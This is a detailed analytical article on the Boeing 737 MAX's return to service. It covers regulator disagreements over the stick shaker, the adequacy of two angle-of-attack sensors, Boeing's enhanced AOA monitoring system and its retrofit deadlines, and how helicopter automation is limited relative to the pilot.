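Several commenters, including the Flight 302 families and the Turkish aviation authority, asked for the evidence behind the FAA's conclusions. Some wanted all of it, while others asked for particular documents, such as the MCAS safety analysis, including its fault trees, which are diagrams showing how combinations of failures could lead to an accident.

The FAA refused to release the data because Boeing had designated it as proprietary. The agency said that the Trade Secrets Act bars its employees from releasing such information, and that the Freedom of Information Act exempts the information from public requests. It also warned that manufacturers who feared disclosure might give regulators only the minimum the law requires, which would make flying less safe. In the FAA's view, the public has a right to know the substance of a proposed rule, but not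 everything needed to reconstruct the technical analysis.

The FAA also said it had published a summary of nearly 100 pages with the proposal, along with Boeing's installation instructions for every design change except one. The exception was probably the flight control software, since Boeing dated the instructions for it November 17, the day before the FAA lifted the grounding. The agency argued that people had enough information to comment, citing the 30 comments it received on whether two angle-of-attack sensors were adequate, some of which made detailed engineering arguments.

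That example favors the FAA, because anyone who knows how the sensors work can discuss how many an aircraft needs. Other questions depend on figures that the FAA has not given. For example, outsiders cannot calculate how much control the pilots keep without the value of the maximum command limit. The FAA also argued that the MCAS code would mean little to anyone without an aircraft or simulator to run it on, but an outside engineer could read a fault tree without either.

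The FAA has since put some records online in its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, which lists safety complaints and documents on MCAS, the stabilizer trim system and stall tests, all subject to legal exemptions from disclosure. The entry for the integrated safety analysis is labeled "letter", so it may be only correspondence about the analysis.

One commenter asked the FAA to disclose any objections its employees had raised to the proposal. The FAA replied only that the final directive represented its considered position. It did not say whether any of its engineers had disagreed, which the public had good reason to ask after the first certification failed.

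Secrecy matters more when so much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. Boeing's analysis was not always favorable to the company, which, according to the directive, itself identified the places where the trim wiring broke the separation rule. But Boeing had underrated the processor fault until FAA pilots tested it, and the public could not repeat that kind of check. Foreign regulators were better placed to do so. The FAA says they reviewed the same Boeing data that it did, and four were carrying out their own reviews of the aircraft.

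## Where did EASA and Transport Canada disagree with the FAA?

The European and Canadian authorities accepted Boeing's new software and wiring. They disagreed with the FAA mostly about what pilots can do, such as how quickly they notice a fault and how much a crew can handle after a vane fails. The main dispute was over the stick shaker, which a faulty vane can set off for the rest of a flight. Canada and Europe let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker, and the FAA did not.

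### Why the FAA's approval was no longer enough

The authority in a manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and other countries then validate that decision, which takes much less work. Canadian officials told the House of Commons that they had spent well over 150,000 hours certifying the Canadian-designed Airbus A220. For the MAX, Canada accepted the FAA's 2017 certification under a mutual agreement, Reuters reported.

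A validating authority can't re-examine everything, so it concentrates on what the manufacturer and the home authority describe as new or critical. In its first review of the MAX, EASA looked closely at the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled spoilers, but nobody had adequately identified MCAS to it as new or critical. Transport Canada asked about MCAS but did not learn everything it could do, according to David Turnbull, its director of aircraft certification. Turnbull gave this account at a February 2021 hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities (*Evidence, Number 016*).

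Nine days after the Ethiopian crash, Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said his country would do its own certification of the new software even if the FAA had already certified it. *Canada to assess Boeing 737 MAX airworthiness without US* (2019) called this a break from protocol. That September, EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament's transport committee that authorities abroad would probably want a second opinion on the FAA's decision. Ky said, "It was not like this a year ago," according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

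Ky gave the committee four conditions for the MAX's return to Europe, which Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety* also listed:

1. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating any of the work to the FAA.
2. EASA had to complete a broader review of the aircraft's safety-critical systems.
3. EASA had to understand both accidents, technically and operationally.
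4. MAX crews had to receive adequate training.

Ky said the second condition was "not very popular with our American colleagues" because it reopened areas that an EU-US treaty had left to the FAA. EASA later judged the third condition met without the final Ethiopian accident report, because the interim report explained the technical causes well enough for its purposes.

Ky also told the committee that a failure of delegation like the one at Boeing "would not happen in our system". That was a confident claim, given that EASA had validated the original MAX. He conceded that an agency of 800 people could not study every software analysis a manufacturer produces, but said EASA had to see everything critical to safety.

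By the end of May 2019, EASA had sent its flight and simulator requirements, which comprised 70 test points, including AOA failures, a runaway stabilizer and flight with MCAS inoperative. About 20 EASA specialists worked on the aircraft over some 20 months. Airport Technology reported that in January 2021 Ky told the same committee that the MAX had met all four conditions.

### What EASA found beyond MCAS

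In its wider review, EASA looked for weaknesses like those of MCAS in other parts of the flight controls and in connected systems, including the displays, alerts, autopilot and air data.

EASA checked Boeing's functional hazard assessments for six systems. In these documents, a manufacturer lists the ways a system can fail and rates how serious each failure would be. A failure rated too low gets too little protection, as happened with MCAS. EASA found no potentially unsafe condition, but it found enough problems to question whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. Boeing agreed to improve its process and to update several safety analyses from the original certification, which EASA would check when it reviewed the 737-10.

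EASA also examined how Boeing analyzed multiple failures and single failures that spread from one system to another. Its pilots flew some of these scenarios in Boeing's engineering simulator, and the results did not always match the expected results in Boeing's documents. EASA does not say which scenarios differed or by how much. It found that human factors received far too little attention in the process.

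The alerting system also had weaknesses. Boeing had kept the older 737's separate lights and messages under the "changed product rule", which lets a manufacturer certify some inherited parts to older standards. EASA says the MAX would have needed a modern centralized system if the latest standard had applied. Turnbull told the House of Commons committee that the policy behind the rule had loopholes, and that Canada would work with the FAA to close them. EASA accepted the old alerts for the return to service, partly because of the 737 NG's record. It added instructions to the flight manual on handling a failure. One pilot flies, the other monitors, and the crew reviews all the alerts before choosing a checklist. Boeing agreed to carry out a full human factors study of the system within 12 months.

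EASA concluded that its concerns about Boeing's methods in developing MCAS "were not an isolated case", but it did not claim to have found a second system as dangerous as MCAS. It dealt with the few unsafe items it found by restricting how airlines could use the aircraft.

EASA found the aircraft's safety analyses inadequate but still trusted the aircraft, mainly because it had tested it itself. Some of its pilots' results differed from Boeing's, but none of those results was unsafe. The tests are good evidence for the scenarios the pilots flew, which were only a selection. For the other scenarios, EASA still relied partly on the kind of analyses it had criticized, which is presumably why it insisted that Boeing improve them.

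### Two European restrictions

The first restriction was a ban on a type of precision approach called RNP AR (Required Navigation Performance – Authorization Required). On these approaches, the aircraft follows a narrow, often curved path, for example between mountains, so a small error in position or altitude can be dangerous. Boeing had not done suitable simulator or flight tests of how a failed AOA vane or other air data sensor would affect the aircraft's accuracy in following the path. EASA ran its own tests in a training simulator, and the results did not fully meet its requirements. EASA (2020) expected the restriction to be temporary.

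The second restriction limited how low a pilot can let a single autopilot fly the aircraft on approach. If the autopilot suddenly makes a violent control movement near the ground, the pilot needs enough height to notice and recover. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would recognize the fault in half a second. EASA found too little evidence for this assumption and used one second instead.

The limits appear in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2021-0039* (2021). The pilot must disconnect the autopilot by 111 feet above the ground in a 737-8 and 130 feet in the longer 737-9. The directive also gives the height lost in demonstrations of such a fault on approach:

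| Start of recovery | 737-8 | 737-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Without delay | 8 feet | 8 feet |
| Within one second of the recognition point | 31 feet | 35 feet |

Up to a second's delay therefore roughly quadrupled the loss, which explains why EASA cared about half a second.

Neither restriction involves MCAS, but EASA attributed both to the same kind of mistake, Boeing's invalid assumptions about how crews react to failures. One second is the safer assumption, though EASA does not publish the evidence for that figure either.

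### Transport Canada's review

After the Lion Air crash and before the second accident, Canada was the only country to require new procedures and additional crew training on top of the FAA's directive, according to Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020). In June 2019, Transport Canada sent the FAA a list of its main concerns, which the other validating authorities later adopted. Its pilots tested their own proposed emergency procedures in a simulator, and in August 2020 they flew Boeing's test aircraft. The department reported well over 15,000 hours of work, about a quarter of the FAA's total.

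Jim Marko, who managed the assessment of aircraft systems at Transport Canada, thought that Boeing should remove MCAS altogether. In November 2019, he wrote to counterparts in the United States, Europe and Brazil that "MCAS has to go", in an email published by The Air Current (2019). He was troubled that new problems kept appearing in the revised software, and doubted that anyone could be sure of having found them all. He proposed accepting slightly different handling in some conditions in exchange for a simpler aircraft. The New York Times reported that an FAA safety engineer, Linh Le, agreed with Marko.

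Marko also called the limit on MCAS's stabilizer movement "ineffective" and listed it as an unresolved high risk. The objection was serious because the pilots' ability to overpower MCAS depends on that limit.

Transport Canada replied at the time that these were working-level views it had not reviewed. Nicholas Robinson, its head of civil aviation, later told the House of Commons committee that managers had explored Marko's idea, and denied a newspaper report that the department had disregarded it. Turnbull said the department had investigated whether the aircraft needed MCAS or other systems to protect it from stalls, and had concluded that it did not, as EASA had from its own flights. By February 2021, Transport Canada had no outstanding formal concerns.

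None of these answers explains what was wrong with the limit in November 2019 or how Boeing fixed it. Boeing worked on the software and its safety analysis for most of another year, so it had time to correct a fault. It is also somewhat reassuring that the department where Marko worked approved the result. But the value of the limit is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether Boeing fixed it.

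Transport Canada (2020) validated Boeing's changes on December 17, 2020. It issued its own directive on January 18, 2021, and reopened Canadian airspace to the MAX two days later. It also needed a temporary legal order to make the pilot training compulsory. The Canada Gazette (2021) explains that Canadian regulations gave the department no power to make airlines follow its training report, although the airlines concerned had already submitted programs that followed it.

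Canada's important addition was a procedure for silencing the stick shaker. Most of its other additions were minor. Transport Canada's directive warned pilots that the AOA DISAGREE message would not appear on the head-up display until a later software update. According to FlightGlobal, it also changed a checklist for conflicting altitude readings, requiring crews to note that the aircraft no longer qualified for airspace where airliners fly with reduced vertical separation. Robinson said that Canada had also removed part of the training on the trim switch because it could have discouraged pilots from using systems available to them in other failures.

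### The case for pulling the breaker

Shutting MCAS off does not stop a false stick shaker warning. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the shaking started as the nose lifted for takeoff and continued until landing. The only practical way to stop it on the MAX was to pull the stick shaker's circuit breaker by hand. A circuit breaker is a safety switch that also cuts the power automatically when a circuit overloads.

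Transport Canada's test pilots studied the problem in a simulator and found the shaker's constant noise and vibration "a significant impediment to the safe operation of the aeroplane" for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week's *Transport Canada To Unground Boeing 737 MAX On Jan. 20* (2021) quotes this finding from the Canadian directive, along with two other benefits of pulling the breaker. Silencing the false shaker could help a crew recognize a genuine stall warning from the working shaker on the other side. Pulling the breaker also cancels a false "elevator feel shift", a function that makes the column heavier when the aircraft seems close to a stall.

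EASA reached the same view through its own simulator tests. Its pilots found that the original checklist for unreliable airspeed, which a crew ends up following after an AOA failure, created an excessive workload. EASA had the checklist rewritten, specifically noting the addition of the breaker option, and said the revision made the workload manageable. But it does not report testing the new checklist with and without the breaker step, so it is hard to tell how much that step contributed to the improvement.

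Both authorities let the pilot decide whether to deactivate a false stick shaker. They also required colored caps on the stick shaker circuit breakers so that a pilot could find the right one. In the European checklist, the crew first sets a safe pitch and thrust and looks for reliable airspeed and altitude readings. The crew may then deactivate the false shaker but must leave the other one on.

### The case against it

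The FAA agreed that silencing a false stick shaker was desirable but objected to using a circuit breaker to do it. It tested the idea with six 737-qualified pilots, three of its certification test pilots and three of its operations pilots, along with a flight test engineer and two human factors specialists. They ran 42 test cases over 15.5 hours in an engineering simulator and a full training simulator, comparing the airspeed checklist with and without the breaker step. They also tried several kinds of collar that made the correct breaker easier to identify and pull.

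The crews eventually managed to pull the breaker, but they couldn't do it with their belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and it took too much attention away from flying and monitoring. One pilot had to leave the seat and took a long time to find the breaker. Section 25.777 of the FAA's code requires that belted pilots between 5 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches tall be able to operate the cockpit controls without obstruction. All the participants agreed that the breaker step might conflict with the intent of that rule. The shortest pilot in the tests was 5 feet 6 inches, so the FAA may have understated the problem for shorter pilots.

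The FAA also considered what would happen if a pilot pulled a neighboring breaker by mistake. In one case, the wrong breaker silenced the stick shaker but created hazards that the crew did not detect. This is the most worrying result, because the silence would suggest to the pilots that they had pulled the right breaker.

The FAA still had to decide whether its own guidance required some way to silence the shaker. That guidance says a crew must be able to suppress a false alert if it interferes with their ability to operate the aircraft safely. The answer depended on how severe the failure was:

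- A "major" failure reduces safety margins and adds to the crew's workload, but the pilots can still do their jobs. The FAA would not require a way to silence the shaker.
- A "hazardous" failure is more severe. Given how likely a false stick shaker is, the FAA would require a way to silence it.

The FAA rated the failure "major", based on simulator tests by its own pilots and Boeing's, the sessions with four airline crews, and similar failures in the 737 NG fleet. Its Technical Advisory Board, asked for an independent opinion, found no objective evidence for a "hazardous" rating. The FAA therefore decided that the risk of pulling a breaker outweighed the benefit of a quieter cockpit.

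### How strong were the two cases?

The regulators mostly tested different things. The FAA's tests showed that the circuit breakers were badly placed, and the Canadian and European tests showed that a false stick shaker adds to a crew's workload. These findings can both be true, but they don't show which problem is worse.

The FAA's "major" rating for a false stick shaker is plausible, though there is reason to be wary of it. Boeing had given the same rating to a false activation of the original MCAS and to the processor fault, and both times it had expected too much of pilots. But those faults kept moving the stabilizer while the crew worked out what to do, whereas a false stick shaker does not change how the aircraft flies. The crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash flew to their destination with the stick shaker active. That is only one crew, but the 737 NG's long record also supports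 the rating.

The step's position in the European checklist weakens both arguments. By the time a crew reaches it, the aircraft should be under control, so one pilot can loosen a harness while the other flies. The difficulty of reaching the breaker therefore matters less than it would just after takeoff, but the breaker also doesn't help the crew in the first few minutes, when the workload is probably highest.

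On balance, the Canadian and European option seems slightly better, because a pilot who finds the breaker too awkward to reach can leave it alone. The best argument against it is that a pilot might pull the wrong breaker, a risk that the colored caps reduce but don't eliminate. A proper switch within the pilots' reach would have met both sides' objections, but none of the three authorities required one for the MAX's return.

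### One aircraft, two procedures

EASA formally declined to adopt the FAA's directive and issued its own, which noted paragraph by paragraph where the two differed. The software was the same in Europe and the United States. The visible difference in the cockpit was the colored caps on the circuit breakers, which EASA also required on newly built aircraft. Britain's CAA's *Airworthiness Directive G-2021-0001 R1* (2021) required the caps too, while Brazil sided with the FAA. After the same failure, an Air Canada crew could therefore pull the breaker, a step that was not in the checklist for US airline crews.

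The FAA called such variations normal. It said a validating authority has to consider only its own airlines and training, while the FAA has to consider how crews everywhere will use the aircraft. Countries often adjust procedures to suit the "knowledge, skills and cultural norms" of their pilots.

Differences between countries' pilots are a poor explanation of this dispute, though they may matter in general. Nobody presented evidence that a rattling control column bothers Canadian pilots more than American ones, or that European pilots can reach the circuit breakers more easily. The FAA was itself divided. According to Aviation Week, specialists in its Flight Standards branch supported having pilots pull a breaker to stop the rattling, while those in Aircraft Certification opposed it. The certification side won, partly because the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, supported it. Dickson was a former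 airline pilot who had flown the 737, and he based his view partly on experiencing the failure and its constant rattle in a simulator.

Transport Canada wrote in *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return* (2021) that its extra measures did not imply that an aircraft in the US configuration was "inherently unsafe", and it let foreign airlines fly their own MAX aircraft into Canada. But Turnbull told the House of Commons committee that being able to disable the shaker was "a required improvement" to bring the workload down to an acceptable level. If so, the workload on an American MAX after the same failure is not acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with the department's statement. Transport Canada probably regarded the procedure as a worthwhile improvement rather than a necessity, which would make Turnbull's wording too strong.

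The authorities had much the same evidence, including Boeing's data and the simulator sessions with airline crews. They still disagreed about whether a crew could cope well enough with a false stick shaker, because no instrument measures that. Each authority had a few pilots fly the failure and then judged how much capacity the pilots had left. Such judgments are much less reliable than measurements of how far a stabilizer moves. They can differ even among experienced pilots in the same agency, so a safety case that depends on one is weaker than its formal severity rating suggests.

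## Are two sensors enough?

The split vane monitor detects a bad vane only when its reading differs from the other vane's. If ice, careless washing or a badly set test instrument makes both vanes wrong in the same way, their readings still match, and the monitor does nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A third vane does not necessarily prevent it, as two incidents with Airbus aircraft showed.

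### When the wrong vanes agree

The Airbus A320 family has three AOA vanes. The flight computers compare their readings and discard one that differs from the other two, which works well as long as only one is wrong.

In November 2008, an A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water three days earlier without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water froze inside two of the three sensors during the flight and held them at nearly the same angle. The pilots later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check the function meant to keep an A320 from stalling. The computers relied on the two frozen sensors, so the function did not act, and the aircraft stalled.

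In November 2014, two vanes froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing away from Bilbao, Spain, and the same function activated when it shouldn't have. The angle of attack that triggers it decreases as the aircraft flies faster, and during the climb it fell below the angle at which the vanes had stuck. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent, according to the BFU, Germany's accident investigators. The crew eventually disabled the function by switching off air data units. On both flights, a third vane was measuring the angle correctly, but the computers didn't use its readings.

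Vanes have frozen on older 737s too. In August 2026, the FAA proposed requiring new heaters on both the left and right AOA sensors of the 737-300, -400 and -500, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Fixes Boeing 737s' Frozen Sensors Causing Fake Stall Freakouts* (2026). Frozen vanes had set off the stick shaker as aircraft accelerated to cruise speed at the top of a climb. The timing suggests the same mechanism as on the Lufthansa flight, with a vane stuck at its climbing angle while the warning threshold fell.

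Some made-up numbers show why shared causes matter. Suppose a vane gives false readings on one flight in 100,000. If the two vanes failed only independently, both would be wrong on one flight in 10 billion. If one failure in 20 had a cause that also affected the other vane, both would be wrong on one flight in 2 million, or 5,000 times as often. A third vane of the same kind wouldn't improve that figure much, because a shared cause that affected only two of the three would still leave the correct vane outvoted. The third vane would still help when only one failed, since the computers could identify which one to discard.

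For MCAS itself, frozen vanes are less dangerous than they were for the two Airbuses. A vane will usually freeze at an ordinary climbing or cruising angle, below the threshold for MCAS, and a reading that stays below the threshold doesn't activate it. MCAS then wouldn't make the control column heavier near a stall, but the aircraft doesn't need it to. The threshold varies with airspeed, so in principle it could fall below a stuck reading. The FAA describes MCAS as activating when the reading rises past the threshold, so it is unclear whether a falling threshold would also activate it. If it would, MCAS would still be limited to one command, which the pilots can counter.

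Two vanes are therefore probably enough for MCAS, but less adequate for the rest of the aircraft. A single bad vane can still corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays and set off the stick shaker, and nothing on the first MAXs to return to service shows the crew which vane is at fault.

### What EASA asked for

EASA traced this weakness to the 737's history. With each generation, the aircraft's systems depended more on AOA data, but separate computers still processed the signals from the two vanes. The 737 NG and the MAX relied heavily on the crew to handle the failure of one vane.

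Norris, an aviation journalist, reported in 2021 that EASA had at first pushed for a third sensor. It then accepted a commitment from Boeing to develop a "synthetic" sensor, which would draw on other sources of data. The plan was to put the new system on the 737-10, the longest MAX, and later add it to aircraft already in service.

Accounts differ on how firmly EASA demanded the system. Broderick (2023), in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, says EASA required it as part of agreeing to the MAX's return. According to Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX*, one regulator asked for it but did not consider it necessary for a safe return. EASA's own report supports Boeing's account on safety, listing the system among improvements to make after the return, for problems that did not make the aircraft unsafe. But EASA had secured a commitment from Boeing, so the request was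 more than a suggestion.

### Estimating the angle without a vane

An aircraft can estimate its angle of attack from other instruments. Pilots discussed the general method in a 2021 forum thread, *737 MAX*. With the wings level and the air still, it comes down to a subtraction:

**angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − flight path angle**

The inertial sensors measure the pitch angle, which is how far the nose points above the horizon. The flight path angle is how steeply the aircraft is climbing. Its sine is the vertical speed divided by the speed along the path.

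Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 knots with its nose 8 degrees up and climbs at 2,000 feet a minute. It covers about 25,300 feet a minute, so its flight path angle is about 4.5 degrees. The angle of attack is the difference, about 3.5 degrees, so a vane that reads 25 degrees at that moment is wrong.

The estimate is less accurate than a good vane. An updraft of 10 feet a second would make it about 1.4 degrees too low at this speed, because the inertial sensors measure movement relative to the ground, not the air. The computer must also avoid using an airspeed that the bad vane has corrupted. Another method estimates the angle of attack from the aircraft's weight, speed and flap setting, which determine the angle the wing needs to hold the aircraft up. This fails if the crew has entered the wrong weight.

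An independent estimate with an error of a degree or two is still accurate enough to catch a vane that is 21 degrees off, as on the Lion Air aircraft. It could also help detect vanes that have frozen together, because the estimate would keep changing while the vane readings stayed the same.

### What Boeing built

It is doubtful that Boeing's system works this way. The fullest public account, Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), describes five software monitors in the air data system that check whether each vane behaves as it should in a given phase of flight. It gives three examples:

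- As the aircraft pitches up and lifts off, the vane should swing briefly to a high value.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed after takeoff, the vane should settle near zero.
- If a bird hits the vane, the reading may jump to a very high value while the vane's heater stops drawing current.

When a vane fails one of these checks, the software either blocks its data or replaces it with a default value, so that other systems don't use false data. Broderick calls the result a third source of AOA data, but then describes the same five monitors watching the same two vanes. Boeing's article mentions no separately calculated angle. "Synthetic" therefore seems to overstate what is mainly a set of plausibility checks, although one of the two monitors that Boeing doesn't describe could use an estimate internally.

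The checks are still an improvement on comparing the vanes. The bird-strike monitor closely matches what happened on Flight 302, where the recorder showed the left vane's heater failing as the vane's reading jumped. Because the Lion Air sensor had a constant error, it would presumably have failed the check for a reading near zero. Boeing has now done much of what the Turkish aviation authority and Ethiopian Airlines proposed in 2020.

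The monitors also check each vane separately, so they can in principle detect when both are wrong at once. A draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*, which sets out pilot training for the 737, lists a new alert that can read AOA FAIL L, R or L+R. The software could not produce the L+R alert if it could only compare one vane with the other.

Vanes that freeze during the climb are harder to detect. They would have moved normally at takeoff and settled normally afterward, and freezing wouldn't make their readings jump, so none of the three checks that Boeing describes would obviously detect them. Protection against the failure on the Lufthansa flight therefore depends on the other two safeguards.

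It is also unclear from Boeing's article how MCAS responds to a flagged vane. If the flight control computers treat AOA FAIL like a detected electrical failure, a bird strike that would once have switched MCAS off could instead leave it running on the remaining vane. The crew would then have more working equipment, but MCAS would lose the cross-check between vanes.

Boeing's main evidence is a search of several million 737 NG and MAX flight records for AOA sensor failures. Its engineers say that one of the new monitors would have caught every failure they found. This is much better than testing only invented failures, but Boeing doesn't say how many failures there were or how many healthy vanes the monitors would have rejected by mistake. The result also depends on how the engineers found the failures. If they looked for vanes that disagreed, they would have missed vanes that froze together.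 Boeing also simulated sensor failures during test flights, and Bill Quashnock, its deputy chief pilot for the 737, said the monitors caught them and gave the correct indications.

### What the crew sees

The new system makes the most difference in the minutes after a vane fails.

| | MAX as returned to service | MAX with enhanced AOA |
|---|---|---|
| False data | Can reach the airspeed and altitude displays | Software blocks or replaces it |
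| Message | AOA DISAGREE, which doesn't identify the bad vane | AOA FAIL, with the side |
| Finding the fault | Crew works through the unreliable airspeed checklist | Display identifies the vane, and the procedure is shorter |
| False stick shaker | Continues unless the crew pulls a circuit breaker, where the authority allows it | Monitors should prevent it, and a switch can stop it |
| False overspeed warning | No dedicated switch | A switch can stop it |

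The switches are a backup for errors that get past the monitors. They also settle the practical side of the stick-shaker dispute, since pilots no longer have to find a circuit breaker to silence the shaker. When a crew silences a warning, a message on the main flight display shows which side they have inhibited, so they are less likely to forget that genuine warnings on that side are silenced too.

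The FAA's training board evaluated the system in May and June 2026 in Boeing's fixed-base simulator. The pilots who evaluated the 737-10 came from the United States, Canada and Ireland, and two worked for the FAA. The board decided that Level A training was enough, so pilots can learn the differences on their own from a bulletin or a manual. The FAA reserves this level for differences that are obvious once pointed out and don't affect safety if a pilot forgets them.

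That seems reasonable for a pilot who moves to an aircraft with the new system, because the alert names the fault. The opposite move is more worrying, because a pilot used to AOA FAIL may next fly an older MAX, where the same failure still produces conflicting speeds and a shaking control column. The board says it did not evaluate this change, yet its table for pilots going from the 737-10 back to the 737-8 also lists Level A for the missing alert and switches. The main safeguard is that all MAX pilots must still practice handling a false high AOA reading during takeoff, in a full simulator or an aircraft, and repeat training on such failures at least every 36 months.

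### The law and its deadlines

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. The 737's separate lights and messages did not meet that standard, and in late 2022 neither the 737-7 nor the 737-10 had its certificate.

Congress waived the deadline for both models in December 2022 but in return required safety improvements across the MAX fleet, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the amended law limits the alerting standard to designs for which a manufacturer applied on or after December 27, 2020. For the MAX, the law instead requires "a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system"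 and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or the equivalent.

This was a defensible bargain. A central alerting system would have helped crews with many kinds of failure. The enhanced AOA system deals with only one, but that kind contributed to both accidents, and the retrofit covers aircraft that the original deadline would not have affected. The law doesn't define "synthetic" but refers to the design that the FAA approves for the 737-10, so Boeing's monitors qualify if the FAA accepts them.

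The FAA certified the 737-10 on October 20, 2026, after a program of nearly 1,000 test flights. It was the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 act, Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reported. The approval started two clocks:

- **From October 20, 2027,** one year after certification, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any individual MAX unless its design includes the improvements. Every new aircraft needs this certificate before it can fly passengers.
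- **From October 20, 2029,** three years after certification, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

Boeing has to pay, because the amendment requires the holder of the type certificate to bear the costs. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a December 2025 notice to airlines, quotes this rule and tells them to expect Boeing's instructions for installing the hardware, including a new cockpit panel, after the 737-10's approval.

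An FAA directive of February 2026 on overheating gives an idea of how many aircraft need the upgrade. It covered 2,119 MAX aircraft worldwide, 771 of them registered in the United States, according to De Alba (2026), in *FAA Mandates Changes to 737 MAX After Overheating*. Finishing the American aircraft in three years means upgrading about 21 a month, or about 59 a month for the worldwide total, not counting any Boeing has delivered since without the system. The job involves a fair amount of wiring in the cockpit and the electronics bay, so Boeing wants airlines to do it during long maintenance visits. Boeing began installing the wiring on new aircraft in the summer of 2022, which should shorten the work on those.

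The FAA plans to monitor the retrofit only on US-registered aircraft. EASA says in its report that Boeing will also retrofit the MAXs already in service but gives no date, and Broderick reported that Boeing had agreed to retrofit the whole fleet within three years.

The FAA approved the 737-7 first, on August 3, 2026. It said it had required a redesigned engine anti-ice system and updates to the model's flight control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). It did not mention enhanced AOA, and the training board's 2021 list of the 737-7's differences includes neither the new alert nor the switches. The 2027 and 2029 deadlines still apply to the 737-7. Boeing says enhanced AOA will become standard on every new MAX now that the 737-10 is certified.

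Airlines had not yet received the 737-10 when the FAA approved it. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expected deliveries to begin in 2027, with WestJet of Canada as the first customer. The FAA's approval also doesn't settle whether the AOA system is acceptable in Europe, where EASA said in 2021 that it would check the system in its own validation of the 737-10.

### What six years of service can show

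When the FAA approved the 737-10, the MAX had been back in service for almost six years, and Ryan still counted only two fatal MAX accidents, those of 2018 and 2019.

That is strong evidence that the revised aircraft is much safer than the first version. For a rough comparison, suppose airlines had an average of 150 MAXs in service during the 22 months before the grounding and 1,000 since the return to service. The early fleet would have had two fatal accidents in 275 aircraft-years. At that rate, there would have been more than 40 fatal accidents in the 6,000 aircraft-years since the return. Even if these fleet sizes are well off, luck can't explain the difference. But airlines changed their training at the same time as the software, and pilots now know that MCAS exists, so we can't tell from the record how much each change contributed.

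The record is much weaker evidence on whether the MAX meets the standard for catastrophic failures, which is roughly one in a billion flight hours. After a given number of hours without an accident, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about three divided by that number. Demonstrating one in a billion would therefore take about 3 billion hours without an accident, or about 400 years if 2,119 aircraft each flew 3,500 hours a year. Regulators have to rely on analysis and tests for failures this rare.

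A period without accidents can also mean that the dangerous fault hasn't happened yet. The MAX entered service in May 2017 and flew with the original MCAS for 17 months without a fatal accident. Most flights don't test MCAS's response to a bad vane, because both vanes work.

Later safety orders provide only limited evidence on whether two sensors are enough. The February 2026 directive, for example, addressed reports of excessive temperatures in the cabin and cockpit, according to the FAA, and did not concern MCAS or the vanes. Regulators issue directives when they find an unsafe condition. If the split vane monitor shuts MCAS off as intended, the airline repairs the sensor and the regulator may have no reason to issue one.

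Those repairs would be better evidence than the absence of accidents. Each vane failure on a MAX since 2020 has been a test of the new software under real conditions, with a crew who didn't expect it. If there had been 30 such failures and MCAS had behaved correctly each time, the same rule of three would put the chance of it misbehaving after a vane failure below about 10 percent. That limit is loose, but it directly measures how MCAS handles a failed vane. Boeing must have many of these cases in the records it searched for the new monitors, and EASA promised in 2021 to analyze operational problems after the MAX returned to service. A published count of the failures, with what MCAS and the crew did in each, would be more informative than several million uneventful flights.

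## Do other aircraft keep automation weaker than the pilot?

The revised MCAS is designed never to move the stabilizer farther than a pilot can counter with the column. Designers of many other aircraft limit automation in a similar way. But some let automation overrule the pilot, and at least one such system has a good record of saving lives.

### Helicopters

Most helicopters drift and tip over if the pilot stops correcting them, so many have a stability augmentation system. Gyroscopes sense unwanted rotation, and small actuators between the pilot's stick and the rotor correct it within a fraction of a second. Designers usually limit these actuators to a small part of the control's travel, about 10 percent on the US Army's Black Hawk.

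If a fault drives an actuator to the end of its range, the helicopter lurches, but the pilot can cancel the error by moving the stick about a tenth of its travel the other way. The drawback is that strong gusts can also push the actuator to its limit, and it then can't correct any further in that direction.

An autopilot needs more than a tenth of the controls' travel to fly a whole route, so many helicopters have a second set of actuators that can move the controls through their full range, but only slowly. These also move the pilot's stick, and the pilot can hold the stick against them. The automation can therefore move the controls quickly only over a short distance.

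The first MCAS moved the stabilizer slowly too, at 0.27 degrees a second. But a helicopter pilot pushes on the same control that the automation is moving, whereas a 737 pilot had to oppose the stabilizer with the elevator, a different and weaker surface. The slow movement gave the crews time, but pulling on the column couldn't cancel the stabilizer movement that had already built up.

### What the rules require

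US law states the principle most plainly for large helicopters. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (1964) requires that an autopilot "can be overpowered by one pilot". Its companion rule, *Stability augmentation, automatic, and power-operated systems* (1984), requires that pilots be able to counteract a failure both by moving the controls in the normal way and by switching off the failed system.

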